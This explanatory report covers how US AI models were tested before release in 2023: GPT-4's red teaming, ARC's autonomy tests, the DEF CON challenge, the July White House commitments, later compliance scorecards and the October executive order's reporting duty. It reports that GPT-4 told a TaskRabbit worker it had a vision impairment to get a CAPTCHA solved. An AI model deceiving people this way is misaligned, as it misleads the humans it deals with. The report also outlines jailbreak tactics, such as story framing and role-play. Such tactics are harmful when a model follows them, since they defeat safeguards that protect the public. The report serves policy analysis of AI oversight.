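# United States routes to government pre-deployment testing of AI models in 2023

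## How AI models were tested before release in early 2023

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. In early 2023 no US law required it. Companies tested their own models, some invited outsiders to help, and each company decided how much testing to do. Later that year the US government moved towards a role in testing. Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July, President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October that required developers to report test results, and the government announced an AI Safety Institute in November. None of these gave officials the right to test unreleased models themselves. The United Kingdom meanwhile set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and sought access to the models for its own staff.

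The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then trains it further to give answers that people prefer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. In the spring of 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 14 March.

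### Tests, weights and access

An evaluation is any planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It can be as simple as giving the model a fixed set of prompts and counting how many answers break a rule. Red teaming is a more hostile kind of evaluation, in which people look for an AI system's flaws by trying to make it fail or do harm. The practice comes from security work, where one team plays the attacker. A red teamer might ask a chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical and, if it refuses, ask for the same instructions in the form of a short story.

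Red teaming can find flaws but can't show that none remain. Testers try only a tiny share of the prompts that users will later try, as Beth Barnes said in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*. (Barnes led the testing team at the Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a research non-profit in California.) The term is also used loosely, so a company that promises to "red team" a model has promised rather little unless it specifies what that involves. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a study of how people use the term, found that exercises called red teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, who took part and with what resources, and which decisions the results fed into.

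What testers can do also depends on their access to the model. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, look inside it and retrain it. Most outsiders can only query a model through a web page or an API (an interface that lets one program use another), and the company's servers send back an answer. The company can log those queries, filter the answers, swap in a different version or close the account. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* treated publishing the weights as a different order of risk because the developer can no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw access.

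Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on examples of a particular task, gives testers more access than querying the model but less than holding its weights. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Testers can use fine-tuning to remove the refusal and see whether the model has the ability. A company can allow fine-tuning on its own servers without handing over the weights, or it can forbid it.

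### Who tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 people took part, chosen for their research or experience in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI admitted that its selection leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably towards the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. The experts tested early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, and later versions whose safeguards were still being developed.

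Expert red teamers put questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They found that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, but they couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI used material from these experts to train the model to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. Its staff also ran automated evaluations, and carried out adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

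ARC tested the narrower question of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, get money and keep itself running without human help. Its testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They gave it a task and described the tools available. When it failed, they supplied a missing tool or corrected a mistake and let it continue, to see whether the failure had a more basic cause. The model had no web browser, so a person acted as one and followed its typed commands. In the best-known test, GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

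ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own, but limits in the testing make it unclear how reassuring this result is. OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model, so the testers corrected by hand the errors they thought fine-tuning would remove. Barnes called some of these fixes hacks. ARC queried the model through an API while the weights were on another server. It never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. In the report released with the product, OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, and listed this as a next step.

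The arrangement left nearly every decision that mattered to OpenAI:

- **The tester.** OpenAI picked the experts and invited ARC.
- **The time.** OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also hired forecasters to study whether the release would speed up a race between developers, and they predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce that risk. OpenAI did not wait.
- **The access.** OpenAI settled which versions outsiders saw and what they could do with them.
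- **Publication.** OpenAI wrote the main public account and chose what went into it. ARC did publish too, but only afterwards: METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) appeared three days after the release. A fuller report followed on 1 August, without transcripts or details of the test set-ups, as *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* records.
- **The release.** ARC had no power to hold it back.

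ARC's team later became a separate organisation, METR, which wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Barnes wanted a much stricter system in which a laboratory would have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not just before releasing one, because using a model inside the company might be almost as risky as releasing it. Companies kept inviting outside testers in the following years. For example, METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report*.

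### Pledges, orders and statutes

A government can influence such decisions through three main instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how long they last.

A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise, which needs no legislation and can be arranged in weeks. The July commitments had no enforcement terms, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can still act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated broken public promises as an example. But this power applies after a company has broken its promise and doesn't give officials access to unreleased models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, responded in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading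 AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary promises were not enough and called for enforceable rules.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). Executive orders mostly instruct government agencies and usually affect private parties only indirectly. To demand something of a company, a president must therefore find an existing statute that allows it. A later president can generally revoke an order with a signature, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of any order that relies on delegated power.

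A statute, which is a law passed by Congress, can place new duties on companies directly, set penalties, create and fund an agency, and give that agency's staff a right to inspect. A new president cannot repeal it alone. Legislation is by far the slowest of the three routes, and Congress passed none on pre-deployment testing of AI models in 2023.

### The White House meeting of 4 May 2023

Seven weeks after GPT-4's release, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four companies at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped in to tell them that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. According to the White House readout (2023), the meeting covered openness with policymakers and the public about AI systems, the ability to evaluate and verify the systems,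 and their security against attack. Both sides agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the chief executives promised to keep talking to the administration. The readout contains no promise of government testing.

The evening before, a reporter asked whether the administration trusted these companies to check their own products, given what had happened with social media. The official on the call did not answer yes or no, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). The official said that companies had an important responsibility, that many had spoken about it, and that the administration wanted a conversation about how they would live up to their words.

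In the one concrete testing plan announced that day, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to let the public test models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, that August. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) stressed the value of testing that was independent of both the companies and the government. At this point, the administration was presenting itself as a sponsor of tests run by others.

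### The DEF CON event

AI Village, which hosts AI sessions at DEF CON, ran the event with the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The company Scale AI built the testing platform. Writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) said that the office helped to design the challenge and that the organisers would share the data with the companies to help them improve their models.

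*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 scored challenges. These included making the model reveal a hidden credit card number, get sums wrong, invent a law, explain how to spy on someone, or add the contestant to a fictional company's list of network administrators. The organisers based the challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles from 2022, so most concerned bias, privacy and false information. No challenge was devoted to weapons or to a model copying itself, the dangers that OpenAI had wanted specialists to examine in GPT-4.

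According to the organisers' count in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. The organisers' slides give 45.39%, perhaps because some entries went ungraded. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that bad arithmetic was the easiest to produce, with a success rate of 76%, against 61% for made-up geography and 45% for false legal information. Many of the methods that worked involved little hacking. Players asked the model to act a part or write a story, or stated something untrue with authority until the model agreed.

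Readers can learn little about any one company's product from these figures. According to the organisers' final report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), they did not label the data by company, and the eight systems ranged from research models with little safety training to models with extra filters. The full results came out in April 2024, eight months after the event, as Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported.

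Apart from those research models, contestants mostly attacked systems that companies had already released. The White House had announced an assessment of "existing" systems. If a tester finds a serious flaw before release, the developer can delay the model, retrain it, limit who gets it or drop it before the flaw reaches the public. After release, the developer can only repair a model that people are already using, and if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Anyone can query a public chatbot, but people outside the company can test an unreleased model only if the company lets them or a law compels it to. DEF CON showed that a crowd could find many faults quickly, but it did not address who gets access to a model before release. When a reporter on the May press call asked whether the testing would continue as new products came out, the official called the event an important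 first step but did not promise further testing.

### Government steps in 2023

- 4 May: White House meeting with four chief executives
- 21 July: voluntary commitments by seven AI companies
- August: public red-teaming event at DEF CON
- 30 October: executive order on AI
- 1 November: announcement of the US AI Safety Institute
- 2 November: launch of the UK AI Safety Institute

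## The July 2023 White House commitments on red teaming

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after Vice President Harris met the four chief executives, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House and announced that they had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) traces the wording to months of back-and-forth that began with the May meeting. Officials also took advice from AI safety and ethics specialists outside the industry. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (CNAS, 2023), the official fact sheet annotated by staff of the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists 20 other governments that the White House consulted.

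The White House (2023) announced that eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 (White House, 2024). Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, thought the original seven already included most of the firms with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. The later group is more mixed. Palantir isn't known to develop frontier models, so a promise to red-team its new ones commits it to little.

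### What the companies promised to test

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out eight commitments in a few pages. Three relate to testing: red teaming, sharing information with other companies and governments, and public reporting. The other five cover protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated audio and images, researching social harms, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

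In the red-teaming commitment, the companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders attack their models. They would develop a detailed programme of red teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, and would draw on "independent domain experts" for it. They would give "significant attention" to five areas:

- **Biological, chemical and radiological risks**, such as whether a model makes it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon.
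- **Cyber capabilities**, such as whether a model helps people find and exploit flaws in software. The text allows that the same skills are useful for defence and that a developer might rightly leave them in.
- **Tool use and interaction with other systems**, including whether a model can control physical equipment.
- **Self-replication**, meaning whether a model can make copies of itself.
- **Societal risks**, such as bias and discrimination.

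OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had already covered most of this list. OpenAI's experts had also asked about nuclear weapons, which the list omits. The DEF CON challenges three weeks later fell mostly under the last heading. Michael Depp, a research associate at CNAS, pointed out that the dangers on the list are mainly old problems in which AI is a new factor, so good red teaming needs people who already work on them.

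"Significant attention" is a loose standard, and the standard for the September signatories is looser. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for this second group, commits companies to giving attention to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new clause also makes red teaming subject to privacy law, regulations and contracts. The first change is sensible because some risks don't apply to some models, and Adobe's image generator, for example, doesn't need to be tested for the ability to copy itself to a new server, but the change lets each company decide what is relevant.

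The red-teaming commitment calls for red teaming "for" major releases but doesn't state that the testing must come before release. In the introduction, the White House wrote that companies must ensure a product is safe before the public gets it, and the fact sheet promised internal and external testing of AI systems "before their release". Everyone seems to have understood the commitment to mean testing before release, but anyone who wanted to hold a company to that timing would have to rely on the introduction and a press document.

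### What happens to the results

The companies promised to publish a report, which developers usually call a system card or model card, for each significant new model release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, serious limitations in the model's performance, the model's effects on matters such as fairness, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. The companies also promised to describe their red-teaming procedures.

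Companies may hold back results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. This is reasonable up to a point, since a full account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack would help others plan one. But the exception leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company is withholding a result for good reason or never ran the test. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* that the text doesn't settle how often companies must report or in how much detail. The text also sets no deadline, so a company could release a model and argue two months later that the report was on its way.

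The information-sharing commitment is weaker still. Companies agreed to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about dangerous new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but the commitment does not require that exchange. The companies will also "engage closely with governments", along with civil society and academia, "as appropriate". A company could withhold every red-team result from the government and still comply with this wording. The executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring some developers to send their results to the government.

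### Which models the promise covers

Where the commitments refer to particular models, they cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This scope exempted every model on the market in July 2023. It also exempted any later model no better than GPT-4, as Fist observed, and probably any specialised system without GPT-4's breadth.

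The clause is hard to apply because "current" can mean two things. If it means current on 21 July 2023, the threshold stays permanently at the level of GPT-4, and nearly every serious new model exceeds it within a couple of years. If it means current on the day of release, the threshold rises with the industry, and the commitment covers only a model that beats every rival then available. Davis Wright Tremaine took the clause to mean "the next generation" of models, which doesn't settle whether later generations are covered. "Overall" is also hard to apply because the text names no benchmark, so it is unclear how to treat a model that is the best at programming and mediocre at everything else.

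Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use from 25 March 2025, is the easy case. It was better than GPT-4 had been in 2023, and Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it was in scope whether "current" means in 2023 or at the time of release. The newsletter Transformer made this argument when Google released the model without a safety report. The only remaining objection is that the model was not released. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, reports that Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch it had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. But the commitments cover "public releases", with no separate category for experiments, and a model that anyone can use for free seems fairly public.

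OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is a less clear case. OpenAI launched it in April 2025, also without a safety report, and a spokesperson said it "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch article excerpted by AllSides (2025). GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming, but OpenAI wasn't presenting it as the strongest model in the world. OpenAI owed no report if the threshold for requiring one rises as the industry advances, but it almost certainly owed one if the threshold stays where it was in July 2023, because GPT-4.1 was well ahead of the original GPT-4.

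The September signatories agreed to a different clause, which covers models more powerful than the same company's most advanced model so far. The difference matters mainly for companies that don't lead the industry. IBM's Granite 3.0, a family of fairly small models for business customers, was not going to beat the industry's best in 2024, so the July clause would not have covered it if the threshold rose with the industry's best model. Under the September clause, IBM has to red-team Granite 3.0 if it is IBM's own best. Oddly, the companies further from the frontier accepted the wider promise. Not all of the original seven seem to have switched to the September clause, since OpenAI published the commitments on its own website with the July clause.

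### What the text leaves open

The commitments would have required little change to OpenAI's testing of GPT-4, which it had released four months earlier. On a fair reading, OpenAI's use of outside experts and its published report would have met the red-teaming and reporting commitments almost in full. None of the limits it put on ARC's testing would have violated them.

The commitments require outside testers to be independent experts but don't name them or explain how a company should choose them. The company can pick the testers, pay them and decide whether they may publish. There is no minimum time for testing, so a few hours of access would count as external red teaming. The commitments don't mention fine-tuning or require that testers see the version the public will get. WilmerHale noted that there is also no common set of tests, which means that two companies can both report successful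 red teaming without anyone being able to compare them. The commitments don't require a company to hold a model back, however bad the results are.

The commitments also leave a gap for models whose weights the developer publishes. Meta had released Llama 2's weights days before the announcement, and Paul Scharre, CNAS's director of studies, noted that an uncensored variant appeared online within a day. According to the fact sheet, companies should release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks, which Scharre called "a gaping hole" in the commitments. Red-teaming the developer's version of an open model reveals little about what people will be running a week later. A useful test would include a version with the safeguards removed, but the companies didn't promise to test one.

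The commitments give government staff no access of any kind. No agency is responsible for checking whether companies comply, and there is no penalty if they don't. White House officials conceded to CNN that they had no enforcement mechanism. The FTC can pursue companies for breaking public promises, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise this vague.

### A "bridge to regulation"

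In the introduction to the commitments, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would be needed. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran AI policy, told CNN that they were "a bridge to where we need to go". According to WilmerHale, Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, said on the day of the announcement that the administration would press Congress for experts and for the authority to hold companies to account.

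Officials justified the commitments largely by the need for speed. Reed said the administration had moved quickly because AI was moving faster than anything it had dealt with before, and several officials had in mind the government's failure to regulate social media early on. They admitted that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, but argued that the commitments as a whole would raise standards. This argument had some merit for red teaming. According to Diamond, most of the companies already ran internal exercises, but they had never all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Reed also expected external red teaming to "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". Once companies were used to admitting outside testers, a regulator or licensing body might take over the testing.

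The companies liked the arrangement. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, called it a "small but positive first step", VentureBeat reported. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went beyond the commitments by supporting a licensing regime for highly capable models. But O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that some smaller competitors and some experts worried that the regulation under discussion would favour rich early leaders who could afford to comply.

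Most critics accepted the commitments as a first step but questioned how companies would be held to them in the meantime. O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, head of the children's media group Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies did not "actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Fist applauded the commitments but wanted companies to have some way of proving they had kept them. He wrote that doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

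A deeper objection is that companies may not keep to their good intentions under competition. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, made this argument to a Senate committee in September 2024. Harris (2024) recalled that Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018 to make time on the site "well spent". TikTok then drew users away, and by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were promoting short viral videos to win them back. If AI companies compete in the same way, a developer that spends three extra months on red teaming will lose customers to one that doesn't, and a voluntary promise to be careful will last only as long as it doesn't hurt business. The White House would presumably reply that this is why laws had to follow. The two sides therefore disagreed less than it seemed, and the commitments' value depended a lot on whether companies would keep them until those laws arrived.

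### The first-year checks

In July 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done. It found some welcome progress, "with big caveats", according to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* Companies were doing more red teaming and watermarking, but it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed, since the companies might have done the same without them. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw good practices in the companies' handling of their own products but thought them "nowhere near" what good governance required.

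A second assessment that summer, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, covered testing in more detail. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought most of them were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. However, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, one of the five areas on the list. Meta responded that it tested its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. This response addresses the danger reasonably well but the commitment less well, since Meta had promised attention to self-replication by name.

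Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Since the commitments set no minimum testing period, even a week of testing might not breach them. More generally, Grant Fergusson of EPIC pointed out that outsiders don't know the results of the companies' red teaming, or exactly what they are testing for.

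### The 2025 scorecard

The most thorough attempt to find out came a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each one an excerpt from the text, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Red teaming accounts for three:

- **Internal red teaming.** The company must distinguish it from external work and show that it covers misuse, societal risks and national security.
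- **External red teaming.** The company must describe an organised exercise and what the outsiders did. A standing reward for reporting bugs doesn't count.
- **Coverage.** The company's red teaming must take in all five areas on the White House list.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. They accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

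The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, the September group 45%. Red teaming went worse than the commitments as a whole, with an average of 35%:

| Company | Internal red teaming | External red teaming | All five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
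| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No |
| Scale AI | No | Yes | No |
| Stability AI | No | Yes | No |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | No |

Nearly every company failed on coverage. Google described tests for weapons and societal risks but not tool use. Microsoft's published framework left out self-replication, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for tool use or self-replication. This fits what Stein-Perlman had seen in 2024. The evidence was stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, the two companies that passed. OpenAI's report on o1 covers the full list. For Anthropic, Wang and colleagues cited red teaming on national security, weapons, and trust and safety, which doesn't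 obviously include tool use, although Anthropic reported separate evaluations of autonomous replication.

A "no" in the table means that the company hadn't published enough evidence, not that it did no testing. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but scored zero because it didn't explain what risks they covered or how the outsiders worked. Apple also said it used internal and external red teamers, but gave too little detail to earn a point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have done the work without disclosing it, because apart from the public reports, the companies never promised to disclose how they kept their commitments.

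The "yes" answers deserve as much suspicion. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their external red-teaming points solely by taking part in the DEF CON event, a public contest held a month before they signed the commitments. Half of the eight points for external red teaming are therefore for participation that the commitments can't have caused, in an event that was hardly pre-deployment testing by domain experts. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to join the same event, got no point. The other four points went to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

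The three red-teaming criteria don't cover when the testing took place, how long it lasted or what access the testers had, so OpenAI's perfect score is compatible with the rushed week that the *Post* described. The researchers also assessed each company's flagship model whether or not the scope clause covered it. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model that was clearly not more powerful than the industry frontier, so Microsoft may have lost some points over a model its commitments didn't cover.

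The overall average is probably slightly too high, because companies whose models don't produce sound or pictures automatically got full marks for the watermarking commitment, which averages 92%. Without that commitment's four indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%. Automatic points also affect the average for protecting model weights, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from whether Palantir gets three automatic points for not being a frontier developer.

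The scores suggest that companies were more willing to describe their red teaming than to publish the results. Only five of the 16 (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) reported results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described their methods but not their findings. Five companies published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers, and of these only Anthropic and OpenAI also reported adversarial testing results. Those two were also the only companies to share non-public information with the government through a regular channel, under agreements they signed with the US institute in 2024.

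Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the month of the announcement, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The forum may not be the reason for this gap, because its members are also the largest developers, with the most staff and the most to publish. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' business. They recommend that future pledges define what counts as compliance and require, for instance, a public report six months after signing. These changes would help to show whether companies acted differently because of a pledge, which can't be determined from the evidence from 2023 and 2024.

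### Missing reports in 2025

The scores stop at the end of 2024, and companies fell short of the reporting commitment in the following months. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online, weeks before publishing its safety report. Meta published a report with Llama 4, but critics found it short and thin, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called such failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce these documents.

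Google told *Fortune* on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but it had still published none a week later. The model card it eventually published was six pages long, and Bankston called its safety information "meager". *Fortune* reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was widely available. The commitments set no deadline and did not define a release, so Google could make this argument, though it was not a very attractive one.

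The missing report also left it unclear who had tested the model. In April, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the US or UK institute. By late August, five months after the public had started using the model, British lawmakers were accusing Google of a breach of trust. A spokesperson then told Fortune (2025) that Google's models undergo checks by the UK institute and other third-party testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

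## The reporting duty in the October 2023 executive order

The July commitments allowed a company to withhold every red-team result from the government. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report on them, including their test results. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects from cloud computing to civil rights. The reporting duty takes up about one page, in section 4.2. Its meaning depends on two definitions in section 3 and on guidance that section 4.1 assigned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops technical standards.

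### Two definitions

Section 3(d) defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, the testing often happens in a controlled environment and together with the developer, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of it. The flaws can be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour, limitations, or risks from misuse.

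In the order's definition of AI red-teaming, the words "often" and "most often" describe usual practice and exclude nothing. Structured testing would qualify whether two employees did it in an afternoon or outside specialists spent six months on it. The definition doesn't specify whether the testing comes before or after release. It is also unclear about which kinds of test count. If a developer gives its model 500 questions about virology and records the score, the test measures an ability and doesn't obviously look for a flaw. The definition's reference to misuse suggests that this test counts, but a company that wanted to report less could argue that it was a benchmark instead.

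Section 3(k) defines the models that the government was worried about. A "dual-use foundation model" is one that:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting missing parts of the data, such as the next word, without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, another word for weights);
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

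The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and escaping human control through deception.

The definition, which is more careful than anything in the July commitments, covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens therefore wouldn't exempt it. The phrase "easily modified" also covers a model that becomes dangerous after a little fine-tuning.

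Nobody can apply the definition in section 3(k) to an untested model. OpenAI needed outside experts and months of work to form even a provisional view of what GPT-4 could do. Because a company can't use the definition to find out in advance whether it has to report, the order also needed a criterion that companies could apply earlier.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". These companies would have to provide information, reports or records "on an ongoing basis" about three things:

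- **Training.** Any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such a model, including the physical and digital security around the training.
- **Weights.** Who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them.
- **Red-team results.** How a finished model performed in relevant red teaming based on NIST's guidance, and what the company did to meet safety objectives, such as fixing the problems that testers found.

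The first item was probably the biggest change, because a company would have to tell the government about a large model while still planning it. None of the July signatories had promised to do that.

The third item depended on guidance that didn't exist yet. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to set guidelines that would "enable" developers to carry out red teaming. Reports were thus due to begin about six months before the guidance. To fill the gap, the order included an interim rule. Until NIST had finished, companies would report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers:

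- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication or propagation.

These are recognisably the items on the July list, without societal risks or chemical and radiological weapons. The omission of these weapons is strange because section 3(k) lists both among the dangers that make a model dual-use. Under the interim rule, a company that tested whether its model helped people make nerve agents had no clear duty to hand over the results.

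Commerce may have noticed the gap. Its later proposal for a permanent regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), repeated the four dangers but added a category for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The proposal attributed this category to section 4.2(a)(i), although the order lists only the three categories above.

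### Disclosure without a duty to test

The interim rule required companies to disclose tests but not to run them. It covered "any" testing that a company "has conducted", so a company that had done no testing had none to report. If a developer finished a model above the threshold and hired biologists who found that it gave useful help with growing a pathogen, the developer had to report this finding and whatever it did in response. If another developer finished a model above the threshold but didn't test it for biological risks, it had to report its training plans and security arrangements, but it could comply without reporting any biology results.

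The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is harder to interpret. It replaces "any" testing "that the company has conducted" with "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance" when red-teamed under the guidance. This could mean that every finished model must have such results, so companies would have to test in order to report them. That reading is plausible, but it relies heavily on a noun phrase. The verb in the clause is "provide", the order sets no minimum amount of testing, and NIST's job was to enable tests. Commerce seems to have read the duty as one of disclosure, since its September 2024 proposal, published after NIST's deadline, still referred to tests that the company "has conducted".

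If the permanent wording required only disclosure, it might have been narrower than the interim rule. The permanent wording covered testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", so a company that used its own methods could have argued that it did not have to report the results.

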